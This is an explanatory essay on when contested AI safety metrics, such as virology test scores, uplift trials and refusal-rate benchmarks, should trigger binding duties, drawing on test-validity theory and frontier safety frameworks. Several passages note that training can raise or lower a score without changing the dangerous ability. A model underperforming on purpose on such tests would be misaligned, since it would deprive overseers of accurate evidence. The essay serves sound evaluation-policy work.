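# When disputed AI safety metrics should trigger binding decisions

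## Safety metrics, thresholds and binding decisions

A safety metric is a number or rating, taken from a test, study or count, that people use to judge how dangerous an AI system is. AI developers and governments increasingly attach duties to such metrics by setting a threshold, which is either a level of the metric or a description of something the system can do. Once a system reaches the threshold, the developer must respond, for instance by restricting access to the system, securing it against theft, reporting it to an authority, delaying its release or not releasing it. The response is a binding decision if the rule requires it and the developer cannot waive it at will.

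Experts often disagree about what AI safety metrics measure. One example is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that the leading model in the test's first results answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 22.1% for virologists working within their own specialties. A model that outscores these virologists might be able to coach an amateur through making a weapon, or it might only be good at answering exam questions. Anyone who attaches a duty to the score is taking a position on which of these is true.

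### From a test score to harm

Inferring harm from a score takes three steps. The first is to infer that the model has a capability, here the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. The second is to infer that the capability opens a route to harm, which means that people with bad intentions can use it and that nothing else stops them. The third is to infer that this route leads to deaths often enough, or in large enough numbers, to matter. In measurement terms, the capability is the construct, a property that nobody can observe directly, and the deaths are the criterion, the outcome that ultimately matters. A metric can be good evidence about one of these without being good evidence about the other.

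The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the most direct check on the first inference. Determined people without expertise would try to produce and release a weapon, some with the model and some without, and researchers would compare their success. Nobody can run this experiment, so developers use substitutes. A few run laboratory tasks with harmless stand-ins for the pathogen. Far more often they use question tests, which are cheap to run and easier than the real task. A model that fails such a test is unlikely to be much use as a weapons adviser, but a pass supports no firm conclusion because the real task is harder. Once models began to outscore virologists on the virology test, their scores could no longer rule out the danger, but did not establish it either.

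*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that came closer to the ideal experiment. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. One group had the internet, and the other also had the leading language models with their safety filters off. These models did well on biology tests, yet 5.2% of the group that used them completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial could not rule out a moderate benefit from the models. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that access to the models multiplied the success rate by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked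 steps.

Sceptics see the trial's result as confirmation that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill of hand and eye that text conveys badly. Their opponents answer that this barrier is overstated, and Chan and colleagues cite one analysis in which newer models accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus. They also cite a 2026 study in which novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, though on computer-based tasks. The trial is also weak evidence about the stronger models released since. A model's score can mislead too, because the model may do better with different prompts, further training or extra tools, and may do worse on new problems than on ones it has in effect memorized.

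Even if everyone agreed on the capability, laboratory skill would be only one of several obstacles. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) identifies three barriers for a lone attacker who wants to start an epidemic: finding a virus that could cause one, making it, and planning the operation without detection. The virology test is mainly relevant to making the virus, so someone who thinks planning is the main obstacle can accept the score and still see little danger.

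Righetti estimates deaths by combining six estimates: how many people have a given level of training, what share of them could make the virus, what share would be caught or stopped, what share would try in a given year, how often an attack would become an epidemic, and how many people would die. In one scenario, AI raises the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points and also helps them plan. The annual chance of a lone-attacker epidemic then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The 90% range for the 14,000 figure is 1,200 to 305,000.

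Expert surveys show that people connect the score only loosely to the harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts. Their median estimate of the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the virology test. Most expected that to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. In a later survey of 77 forecasters and experts, reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* by Parry, Williams and colleagues, the median estimate for a similar outbreak was again 0.3%. The two panels differed, so the comparison is rough, but there is no sign of the fivefold increase that the first panel expected if AI reached that score. The second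 panel expected 27% of novices with models to finish the laboratory trial. After learning that about 5% had done so, it lowered its median risk estimate only to 0.2%.

Larger trials can narrow disagreement about how much a model helps a novice, but no trial can measure how many people would try to start an epidemic.

### Four kinds of threshold

A rule can set its threshold at any point on this chain, or ahead of it. A compute threshold comes first because it counts the calculations used to train the model. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, rates compute thresholds the easiest kind to measure and notes that more compute does not always mean more risk. A compute threshold also has no particular connection to virology.

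A capability threshold describes what a model can do or help someone do. It is the most common kind in company policies on cyberattacks because it tracks risk better than compute does and is easier to measure than risk itself. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a rule might apply once the estimated yearly chance of an AI-assisted epidemic passes some figure. Risk is what people care about, but Righetti's wide ranges show how hard a risk threshold would be to enforce.

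An incident threshold is triggered by an event, such as the discovery that a user has planned an attack with a model's help. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the state's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), sets up a system for reporting critical safety incidents. An incident leaves less room for argument about whether danger exists, but for an epidemic the evidence may arrive too late. The Carnegie Endowment paper suggests that reacting to events suits harms that build up from many small cases. The Frontier Model Forum also lists "outcome" thresholds, which are based on how far AI would advance a given threat scenario. These depend on a forecast, so they belong with capability thresholds rather than incident thresholds.

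Developers seldom rely on one score to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a common progression. A developer first compares the new model with an older one already judged safe. If the comparison is inconclusive, it tests for the specific skills that experts regard as bottlenecks, and if no bottleneck remains, it simulates a large part of the attack with human participants. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test that combines the first and last steps. The company gave novices five hours to plan the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, using either its Beam model or an existing model, Kimi K3, and treated the result as one input to its risk assessment.

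Reflection assessed what Beam adds to a model that people can already use. OpenAI's policy, as of late 2025, was to assess what a model adds to the tools available in 2021. Because the baselines differ, a model could easily pass one test and fail the other, even if everyone agreed on the measurements.

### From voluntary commitments to law

The same threshold can bind a developer in different ways. The developer may write it into its own policy, which it can later change. A law may require the developer to publish such a policy and follow it. Or a regulator may set the threshold, leaving the developer no choice over where it sits or what happens when it is crossed.

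Company policies came first. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first policy followed that September. The core of the idea is the if-then commitment: if a model has a certain capability, the developer will delay the model until certain protections are in place. The Carnegie Endowment paper presents this as a compromise between people who expect dangerous capabilities soon and people who expect them late or never, since the second group gives up little by agreeing. The compromise does not help when people disagree about whether a model already has the capability.

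At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, as a last resort, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies, usually called frontier safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts how many of the twelve policies contain each of nine elements.

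| Element | Policies that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse of a released model | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy it | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| A schedule for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
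| Testing that tries to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Every company promises safeguards and oversight. Thresholds and conditions for stopping, which would turn a test result into a binding decision, are less common. The thresholds are also loosely worded. Anthropic's biological threshold at the time covered models that could "significantly help" people with basic technical training, and OpenAI's required "meaningful" assistance. Both companies changed their policies in 2026.

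Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve policies against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest was 34%. These criteria are demanding for a field only a few years old, but one finding does not depend on them: most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, so an outsider cannot predict what a company will do or tell afterwards whether it kept its word.

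This matters more now that legislators have built on the policies. California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that includes their thresholds for catastrophic risk. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), reports that New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting. In the European Union, developers can show compliance with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, which asks them to define measurable tiers of risk. In both California and the EU, the developer still drafts the thresholds. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, so a company that commits to little in writing has little exposure to these fines. Stelling and colleagues also note that the meaning of "violation" is legally unclear.

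### False and missed triggers

A threshold can fail in two ways. A false trigger occurs when someone declares that a system has crossed the threshold, but the system is not dangerous in the relevant way. A missed trigger occurs when a system is dangerous in that way, but nobody declares that it has crossed the threshold. Both definitions depend on the declaration as well as the test, so a missed trigger can result from a bad test or from a developer explaining away an accurate warning.

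A rule restricting any model able to outscore virologists would have applied to leading models by the spring of 2025. If the laboratory trial fairly represents how much those models could help novices, the rule would have produced a false trigger and hindered medical researchers, among others. If the trial was too small, or if attackers with somewhat more training would have gained more, a rule that required laboratory proof would have produced a missed trigger. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same dilemma for legislators, who may entrench ineffective policies if they act early and leave society exposed if they act late.

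One remedy is a buffer, where the duty begins when tests suggest that a dangerous capability is near. This reduces missed triggers but adds false ones. Another remedy is to separate a first alarm from a confirmed finding, as Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues did at Amazon in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). They had non-experts draft plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, with and without a model, and experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. By one measure, the model gave expert-level instruction across the domains, but only the radiological plans showed a confirmed improvement over what people achieved with public tools. A threshold based on expert-level instruction would therefore have raised an alarm in several domains, while one based on material improvement would have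 raised it in only one.

Better tests would reduce both errors, but a developer has to decide about a model before those tests exist. Whoever writes the rule must therefore choose which error to risk and how much to demand of the developer while the evidence is incomplete. If people disagree about what a metric means, when should crossing a threshold on it oblige someone to act, and what should they have to do?

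## Deciding what kind of validity a decision needs

The obligations a threshold can reasonably place on a developer depend on what a high score is evidence of. A rule-writer might claim that systems with high scores go on to cause more harm, which is a claim about criterion validity that outcome data can test. If the claim is instead that a high score reveals a dangerous capability, it concerns construct validity, and testing it requires a theory of the capability as well as data. Psychologists worked out this distinction in the 1950s, when they were using tests to make decisions about people and often had no outcome to check the scores against.

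### Predicting an outcome and measuring a property

Cronbach and Meehl (1955) gave the classic account in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. To establish criterion validity, a tester gives the test, obtains an independent measure of the outcome, and calculates how closely the two correlate. The study concerns predictive validity if the outcome comes later, and concurrent validity if the tester collects both measures at about the same time. Concurrent validity matters when a test is meant to replace one that takes more work, such as a multiple-choice spelling test in place of dictation. An employer can hire people by their scores on a block puzzle if the scores predict good work, even without knowing why they do or caring whether the people hired can arrange blocks.

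Construct validity matters when no available outcome fully captures the property of interest. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The correlation needs no interpretation if the test is used only to predict sweating. But if someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, it might instead measure ambition, since ambitious students might sweat too. Researchers would look for other signs of anxiety, such as whether friends rate high scorers as tense. They would also check whether scores are unrelated to career aims, which would count against ambition.

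These checks depend on a theory of how anxiety relates to other things. Cronbach and Meehl call such a theory a nomological network, a system of laws that connects a construct to other constructs and to things people can observe. The construct gets its meaning from its place in the network, so people with different networks can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. If one person uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, a study that convinces the second person that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the first that it does not. Similarly, in the dispute over tacit knowledge in biology, someone who thinks that laboratory success depends mainly on manual skill will not change their mind because a model does well on another written test.

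A failed prediction is also hard to interpret. Cronbach and Meehl list three explanations: the test does not measure the construct, the theory is wrong, or the experiment was flawed. Any of the three could explain the unclear result of the 2025 laboratory trial. The biology tests might measure the wrong ability, knowledge might matter less in the laboratory than people assumed, or the trial might have been too small.

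Psychologists have often neglected this work. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers test their measures against a nomological network, so nobody knows whether many popular measures are valid. AI researchers have a similar problem. Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring what matters* that only about half of 445 AI benchmarks came with an argument that they measure what they are meant to measure.

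### From a score to a use

*Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) argues that validating an interpretation of a score does not validate a use based on it, such as a decision, and that more ambitious claims need more support. *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (Kane, 1990) proposes writing out every inference and assumption between the score and the decision, then gathering evidence on the most doubtful ones. Without such a list, testers tend to collect whatever evidence is easiest to get.

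*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that good predictive performance does not by itself justify a use, and that whoever proposes the use has to show validity for that purpose. The claim that a model knows as much virology as an expert therefore needs a separate defence from the claim that the developer should withhold it. The decision to withhold also depends on what novices could do with the knowledge, what help they could get elsewhere, and what harm the restriction would do.

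*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) describes two ways a score can misrepresent a construct. A test may be too narrow and leave out part of the construct, or the scores may partly reflect something else. For example, a science test with difficult reading passages understates what poor readers know about science. Yet if the tester only wants to predict performance in a job that requires both science and reading, the difficult passages may improve the prediction. Similarly, a virology test that partly measures general reasoning would be a worse measure of virology, but possibly a better predictor of harm, since reasoning would help an attacker too.

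Messick also treats the consequences of using a test as part of its validity. A bad consequence counts against the test's validity only if it comes from a fault in the test, such as leaving out a relevant skill or adding an irrelevant difficulty. Changing the test can fix such a fault. If people have used an accurate score in a harmful way, that is a policy problem.

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) rejects this broad conception. It argues that a test is valid for measuring an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Borsboom's thesis, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, explains why correlation is not enough. The loudness of thunder may correlate perfectly with the intensity of lightning, but measuring one does not measure the other. Height and weight correlate at about 0.80, but a bathroom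 scale does not measure height. On this view, checking correlations and consequences is validation, the work of finding out whether a test is valid, and should not be confused with validity itself.

A rule-writer does not have to settle what "validity" means. Someone must still examine the rule's consequences, whatever that work is called. But the objection from Borsboom and colleagues has two practical implications.

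A correlation can break down when people act on it. Training a model on a test's questions may raise its score without increasing the dangerous ability, and training it to answer those questions badly may lower the score without removing the ability. Cronbach and Meehl argue similarly that if coaching improves pupils' test results but not their schoolwork, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. To judge whether a score will still track the ability once developers try to change the score, a rule-writer needs some idea of what causes it.

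The other implication is that the supposed attribute may not exist as a single thing. Borsboom's example is socioeconomic status, which researchers calculate from salary, education and neighborhood. Borsboom calls this indexing rather than measurement, because researchers construct the quantity by choosing its components, and they can defend that choice only as conventional or useful. A risk tier that combines a model's scores on several tests is probably also an index. A legislature can define one, but should defend it by how well it sorts dangerous systems from safe ones, without claiming that it detects a hidden property called dangerousness. It can defend a compute threshold the same way.

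### When a rule can do without a theory

Suppose regulators had a test of persuasive ability and records of how much money people lost to fraud committed with each of many released models. If the scores reliably predicted the losses, they could attach a duty to a high score even if experts disagreed about what persuasion is. The argument for the rule would rest on criterion validity, so a critic would have to challenge the records or the prediction.

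Even then, the rule would be safest for models similar to those in the records. Cronbach and Meehl note that counselors often have to predict behavior in situations nobody has studied, so they must rely on a general construct such as anxiety. A regulator faces the same difficulty with a new model that has abilities its predecessors lacked. The size of a correlation also depends on which systems researchers compare. Borsboom points out that an accurate ruler's readings show no correlation with length when all the rods are the same length. If researchers studied only leading models with nearly identical scores, a useful test could appear to predict nothing.

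Catastrophes offer almost no records of this kind. For example, twenty years without a large human-caused epidemic would do little to show which of the two risk estimates from the Forecasting Research Institute's first survey was right. The chance of seeing no such epidemic in that time would be 94% if the true yearly risk were a constant 0.3%, and still 74% if it were 1.5%. Developers, meanwhile, release new models every few months.

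For some constructs, researchers have not even agreed on a substitute for the outcome. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews evidence on properties such as situational awareness, but leaves out criterion validity because the tests have no established standard for comparison. A rule based on such a test depends almost entirely on the test's construct validity.

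When criterion studies are impossible, Messick allows testers to rely more on evidence that the test measures its construct and that the construct is relevant to the outcome, provided they argue convincingly despite the gap. Cronbach and Meehl are stricter. Until there is evidence for a test, they say, its users cannot justify basing "terminal decisions" on it and should treat its results as suggestions to confirm by other means. These positions conflict less for AI than they may seem to, because many duties are not terminal. For example, a poorly validated score could justify an order to run a better test even if it could not justify a permanent ban.

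### Partial criteria

Researchers can't check a metric against a catastrophe in advance, but they can check it against events that are closer to the harm than a test score is. The three partial criteria of this kind available for AI are uplift trials, real tasks and incidents.

If the construct is the ability to help novices, an uplift trial such as the 2025 laboratory trial is about the most direct evidence available. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that a trial can still fail to measure its construct if it covers only the part of the work that AI makes easier or rewards superficial fluency. For instance, if experts grade written attack plans, a model might raise the grades by making the plans longer and more polished. The result also may not apply to people unlike the volunteers, such as an attacker with more training, months to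 work and a stronger motive.

Performance on real tasks is a more natural criterion when the model can do the harmful work itself. For example, researchers might ask a model to break into a realistic copy of a company's network. This resembles what Cronbach and Meehl call a work sample, where the tester may care about the tested behavior itself. But *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) also raises the question of whether the score predicts performance after deployment. The copied network may have no staff watching for intruders, so success there doesn't show whether a model could defeat people who respond to an attack. A similar problem arises in medicine. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* cites a 2016 study in which a system closely matched a standard derived from ophthalmologists' judgments on past cases. That is good concurrent validity, but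 showing that the system was useful in a clinic still required separate evidence.

Incidents are the only partial criterion that involves actual harm or attempts to cause it. They are hard to count because victims and companies may not report them and failed attempts may go unnoticed. Even a well-documented incident may not show whether the attacker would have succeeded without AI. A lack of incidents may mean either that the model is harmless or that its safeguards are working. For catastrophes, the available incidents are mostly smaller events, which help to predict a large event only if the two have similar causes. A rule-writer who relies on them therefore still needs a theory of how the harm happens.

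### What the thermometer shows

The history of temperature, an example Cronbach and Meehl use, suggests that people can build a dependable measure before they have a settled theory of what it measures. The idea of temperature began with some objects feeling hotter than others. Mercury has no obvious connection with that feeling, but a column of it expanded roughly as things felt hotter. Observers also agreed on the readings, and thermometers revealed regularities that touch could not, such as samples of the same material melting at almost the same temperature. Later, the kinetic theory explained heat as the motion of particles too small to see. By then the thermometer had replaced touch as the standard, although people had first trusted it because it agreed with touch.

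The historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004) how much work this took. According to NYU lecture notes on the book, the astronomer Edmond Halley complained in 1693 that each thermometer maker kept a private standard. Granados Mateo writes in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that the Royal Society in London appointed a committee to deal with the problem in 1776, when even the best thermometers' readings for boiling water differed by several degrees Fahrenheit. The boiling point varied with air pressure and with the way the water boiled. The experimenter Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking the air out of a flask of water, which then reached 112.2°C before it boiled. Scientists eventually found that steam at standard pressure was a more reliable reference.

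Mercury, alcohol and water thermometers set to the same values at freezing and boiling still disagreed at temperatures in between. When the mercury thermometer read 50°C, the alcohol one read 44°C and the water one 26°C, according to a table by Chang reproduced in NYU lecture notes. To find out which liquid expanded evenly, an experimenter would have needed to know the true temperature already.

In the nineteenth century, the French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault made progress without breaking this circle by checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other when their construction varied. At high temperatures, mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass diverged by more than 5°C, while air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3°C. This showed that air thermometers were more consistent, though not that they gave the true temperature.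 Consistency mattered because a measure that gives one object several incompatible temperatures is a poor standard, whatever temperature turns out to be.

AI testers can borrow Regnault's method. They can have several teams test the same model, or use different sets of questions written to the same specification, and compare the results. If the results vary by more than the gap between the score and the threshold, the metric cannot show whether the model is above or below the threshold. People can agree that the metric has this limit even if they disagree about what the capability is.

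*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that AI benchmarks differ from rulers and scales because they measure abstract constructs indirectly. Chang's history weakens this contrast, because temperature was also an abstract quantity that people had to measure indirectly. Two other differences between thermometers and AI metrics are more serious. Anyone could check an early thermometer against touch as often as they liked, but nobody has an equivalent rough sense of catastrophic risk. Developers may also change their models because a law refers to a metric, whereas mercury behaves the same regardless of the law.

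Agreement between instruments can also mislead, because several AI tests may share a bias. If all the tests are text questions written by experts, for example, they may all miss manual skill. Chang found something similar in the history of measuring furnace temperatures. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured them by the shrinkage of clay. Critics preferred other methods, but Chang concludes that those methods were as poorly established as Wedgwood's and that their main strength was their agreement with each other. Regnault's later comparisons did not settle the matter, because they reached only about 340°C, according to NYU's notes on the episode. Tests on harmless tasks may likewise stop well short of the conditions that matter in an attack.

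The thermometer is therefore a good precedent for using a consistent metric before its theory is settled, within the range where people have checked it, but a weak one for treating a consistent score as a measure of catastrophic danger. Even a perfect thermometer cannot show which temperatures are dangerous to a patient, so doctors had to learn that from patients.

### Questions to ask about a metric

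Rule-writers can ask the following questions about any safety metric. The example throughout is a proposed rule that would require developers to restrict any model that outscores virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

1. What will the metric decide, and what has to be true for that decision to be right? An order to run a laboratory trial needs only a reasonable suspicion that the model could help an attacker. A restriction needs the stronger claim that the model would give novices substantial help that they could not easily get elsewhere.

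2. Has anyone compared the metric with the harm or with a partial criterion? Nobody can compare virology scores with deaths from AI-assisted epidemics. The closest evidence is the laboratory trial, and its result was inconclusive.

3. What construct does the metric stand for, and do the people applying the rule mean the same thing by it? "Ability to help a novice make a weapon" could mean speeding up a single step or guiding someone through the whole process. The same model might have one ability and lack the other, so the rule should specify which it means.

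4. What else could raise or lower the score? Memorized questions could raise a model's virology score, and poor prompting could lower it.

5. Do different testers get the same result? One team might give the model search tools and several attempts, while another allows a single unaided answer. If only one of them finds that it outscores virologists, the rule has to specify the procedure before the threshold means anything.

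6. Has anyone checked the metric on systems like this one? The laboratory trial offers little reassurance about a later model that can also watch a novice work and correct mistakes.

7. Will the score keep its meaning once a duty depends on it? A developer could remove the test's topics from the training data and bring the score below the line. Testers would then need fresh laboratory problems to find out whether the model had lost the dangerous ability or only the ability to pass this test.

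8. If the rule causes harm, will a fault in the test be the reason? A restriction could cost vaccine researchers a useful tool. If the model really could help attackers, that loss is a price for policymakers to weigh against the protection. If the model had memorized the answers, the researchers would be paying for a measurement error.

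## Checking what AI safety tests measure

People who build AI tests rarely gather the evidence needed to answer these questions. Bean and colleagues looked for it in papers that introduced new benchmarks. They started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences, used keywords and a language model to narrow them to 522, and gave those to 29 specialists, who kept 445. When two specialists read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement), so the percentages are approximate.

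About 78% of the benchmarks came with a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Alignment benchmarks often had this problem because they targeted qualities such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 31% compared their results with those from a more realistic setting. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. This matters most when a score is near a threshold. If a model answers half of a 250-question test correctly, its score has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way from the choice of questions alone. If a duty began at 52%, the test could not show whether the duty applied to that model.

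Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks built specifically for safety. They coded the benchmarks by hand and treat their counts as indicative. About 8% of the benchmarks concerned alignment. 170 checked only for risks that the designers already knew about, usually with a fixed list of prompts, and 2 looked for entirely unforeseen behavior. Only 72 came with a statement of which risks they left out. About two thirds tested a single exchange, although people usually talk to a model for longer.

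The scoring was also crude. In 166 of the benchmarks, the main or only result was the share of responses that passed or failed, so a mild insult and a usable weapon recipe could each count as one failure. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those included a principled reason for the levels chosen. Yu and colleagues add that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm, because nobody has established how the scale relates to harm. A regulator can still use a threshold on such a score to separate better models from worse ones, but cannot treat it as a limit on risk.

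### From refusal rates to exposure

Many safety benchmarks report a refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Yu and colleagues propose converting it into an estimate of how often users receive a harmful answer:

exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Prevalence is the share of real queries that ask for a given kind of content. The paper's example is Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. It refused 97.8% of the self-harm requests in a benchmark called AIR 2024, so it answered 2.2%. In WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, about 5 in 10,000 queries concern self-harm. Multiplying that prevalence by the 2.2% answer rate gives about 11 harmful answers per million queries.

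| Content | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Harmful answers per million queries, recomputed | Harmful answers per million queries, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 | 10 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 | 70 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,500 | 11,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,000 | 1,200 |

The last two printed figures do not follow from the formula, which gives about 1.5 in 1,000 queries for violence, not 11.5, and about 9 in 1,000 for sexual content, not 1.2. Swapping the two prevalences gives exactly the printed figures, so a swap is the likely cause. A regulator who relied on the printed figures would worry most about violent content, although the listed inputs imply that the model produces harmful sexual content about six times as often.

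After the correction, two models with the same average refusal rate could still expose users to very different amounts of harmful content. The refusal rates all lie between about 80% and 98%, but the estimated exposures differ by a factor of about 800.

The estimate could still be wrong because benchmark prompts may be easier or harder to refuse than the ones people actually send, and ChatGPT's users may ask for different things from Claude's. Exposure also doesn't measure severity. Suppose that one query in ten million sought help with a pandemic virus and the model answered 5% of them. The exposure would be one in 200 million, far below anything in the table, yet a service with a billion queries a day would give five such answers daily. The conversion is therefore more useful for frequent, smaller harms than for rare catastrophes.

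Yu and colleagues include severity in a second example, on copyright. GPT-4 Turbo failed 0.6% of a benchmark's copyright tests. They multiply that rate by rough estimates of how often users try such requests, how often infringement leads to legal action, the number of queries on a mid-sized platform, and the typical damages. This gives a liability of about $10,000 a year, which would exceed $1 million with damages at the high end of the range, and almost all of that variation comes from estimates outside the test.

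A third example, on teenagers' mental health, shows how much an estimate of harm can depend on exposure. In conversations about suicide attempts that led to injury, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 each gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. Yet the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for the OpenAI model, mostly because Yu and colleagues assumed that it reached 59% of the relevant users and the Anthropic model 3%. An exposure threshold would therefore be more likely to trigger decisions about popular products. That is reasonable if the aim is to limit total harm, but the higher burden doesn't mean that the OpenAI model responded worse in these conversations.

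### Separating ability from model size

Test scores also mix a model's specific abilities with its general ability. A model might do well on virology questions because it is good at virology, or because it is large and does well on nearly everything. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) tries to separate the two using results from 4,395 openly available language models on 19 sets of reasoning problems. None of the problems concerned safety, but the method could apply to safety tests.

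The starting point is factor analysis, which psychologists use to find the abilities behind people's test results. It assumes that

B = LF + E

where B is the table of scores, F holds each model's unobserved abilities, and L holds the loadings, meaning how strongly each test draws on each ability. E is the error, such as the effect of a confusing answer format in one test. Only B is observable. The researcher estimates the rest from which scores tend to rise and fall together.

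Kearns suspected that factor analysis would mistake size for an ability, because larger models tend to do better on everything. The second step therefore makes each ability depend on size:

ability = w × log(n) + remainder

Here n is the number of parameters, the learned numbers that make up a model, and w is how much the ability grows with size. The remainder is how a model differs from others of the same size.

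The third step allows for the shape of the scores. A model that guesses on a two-option test still gets about half the answers right, and no model can exceed 100%, so scores follow an S-shaped curve:

score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp[−a(ability − b)])

The constant c is the success rate from guessing, b is the difficulty of the test, and a is how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. Kearns inverted this curve to put the scores on a scale where a straight-line relationship made sense, then fitted the first two steps to the converted scores.

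Ordinary factor analysis of the raw scores produced one dominant factor, accounting for 72% of the variation the tests shared. In Kearns's full model, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%, which looks more like a set of distinct abilities. Removing the size term but keeping the S-shaped curve gave nearly the same result, 41% and 37%, so the curve seems to have split the dominant factor with little contribution from the size term. Including the size term improved fit on measures that penalize complexity, but the version without it did better on other measures.

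Kearns also tested how well the method predicts high scores. For each set of problems in turn, the method estimated abilities from the other 18 sets, learned from the lowest 80% of scores on the withheld set, and predicted the top 20%. Its average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for an existing method and 3.561 for a prediction from model size alone. The advantage over the existing method was not statistically significant, and a single set of problems accounts for about 70% of it. The much larger advantage over size alone supports the view that tests contain information about abilities that a parameter count misses. A threshold on size or compute would probably discard much of that information.

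A developer could run a similar but simpler check by testing whether virology scores rise and fall with scores on history trivia as closely as with scores on other biology tests. If they do, a high virology score is weak evidence of any special skill in virology. This check needs scores from many models. Kearns had thousands of models, but only a few companies build models near the thresholds that matter, and those companies choose which ones to release.

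### Novices at the keyboard and in the laboratory

On the Virology Capabilities Test, the leading model outscored 94% of the expert virologists. Two studies then examined how novices performed with help from such models, one on computer-based problems and the other on laboratory work.

The estimate that models made novices 4.16 times as accurate comes from the computer study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). The study was only partly a randomized trial. Ten people without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks with only the internet. Another 47 people, with technical training and programming experience, each typically completed one long task, and the researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without models.

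The 95% range around the estimate was 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The experts could use the internet but had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this comparison somewhat favors the novices.

In the laboratory study, a 2025 trial, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 people to the group with language models and 76 to the internet group. Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Participants received training only in safety and the use of language models, and had to work out for themselves which materials to request. Only nine people completed the core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

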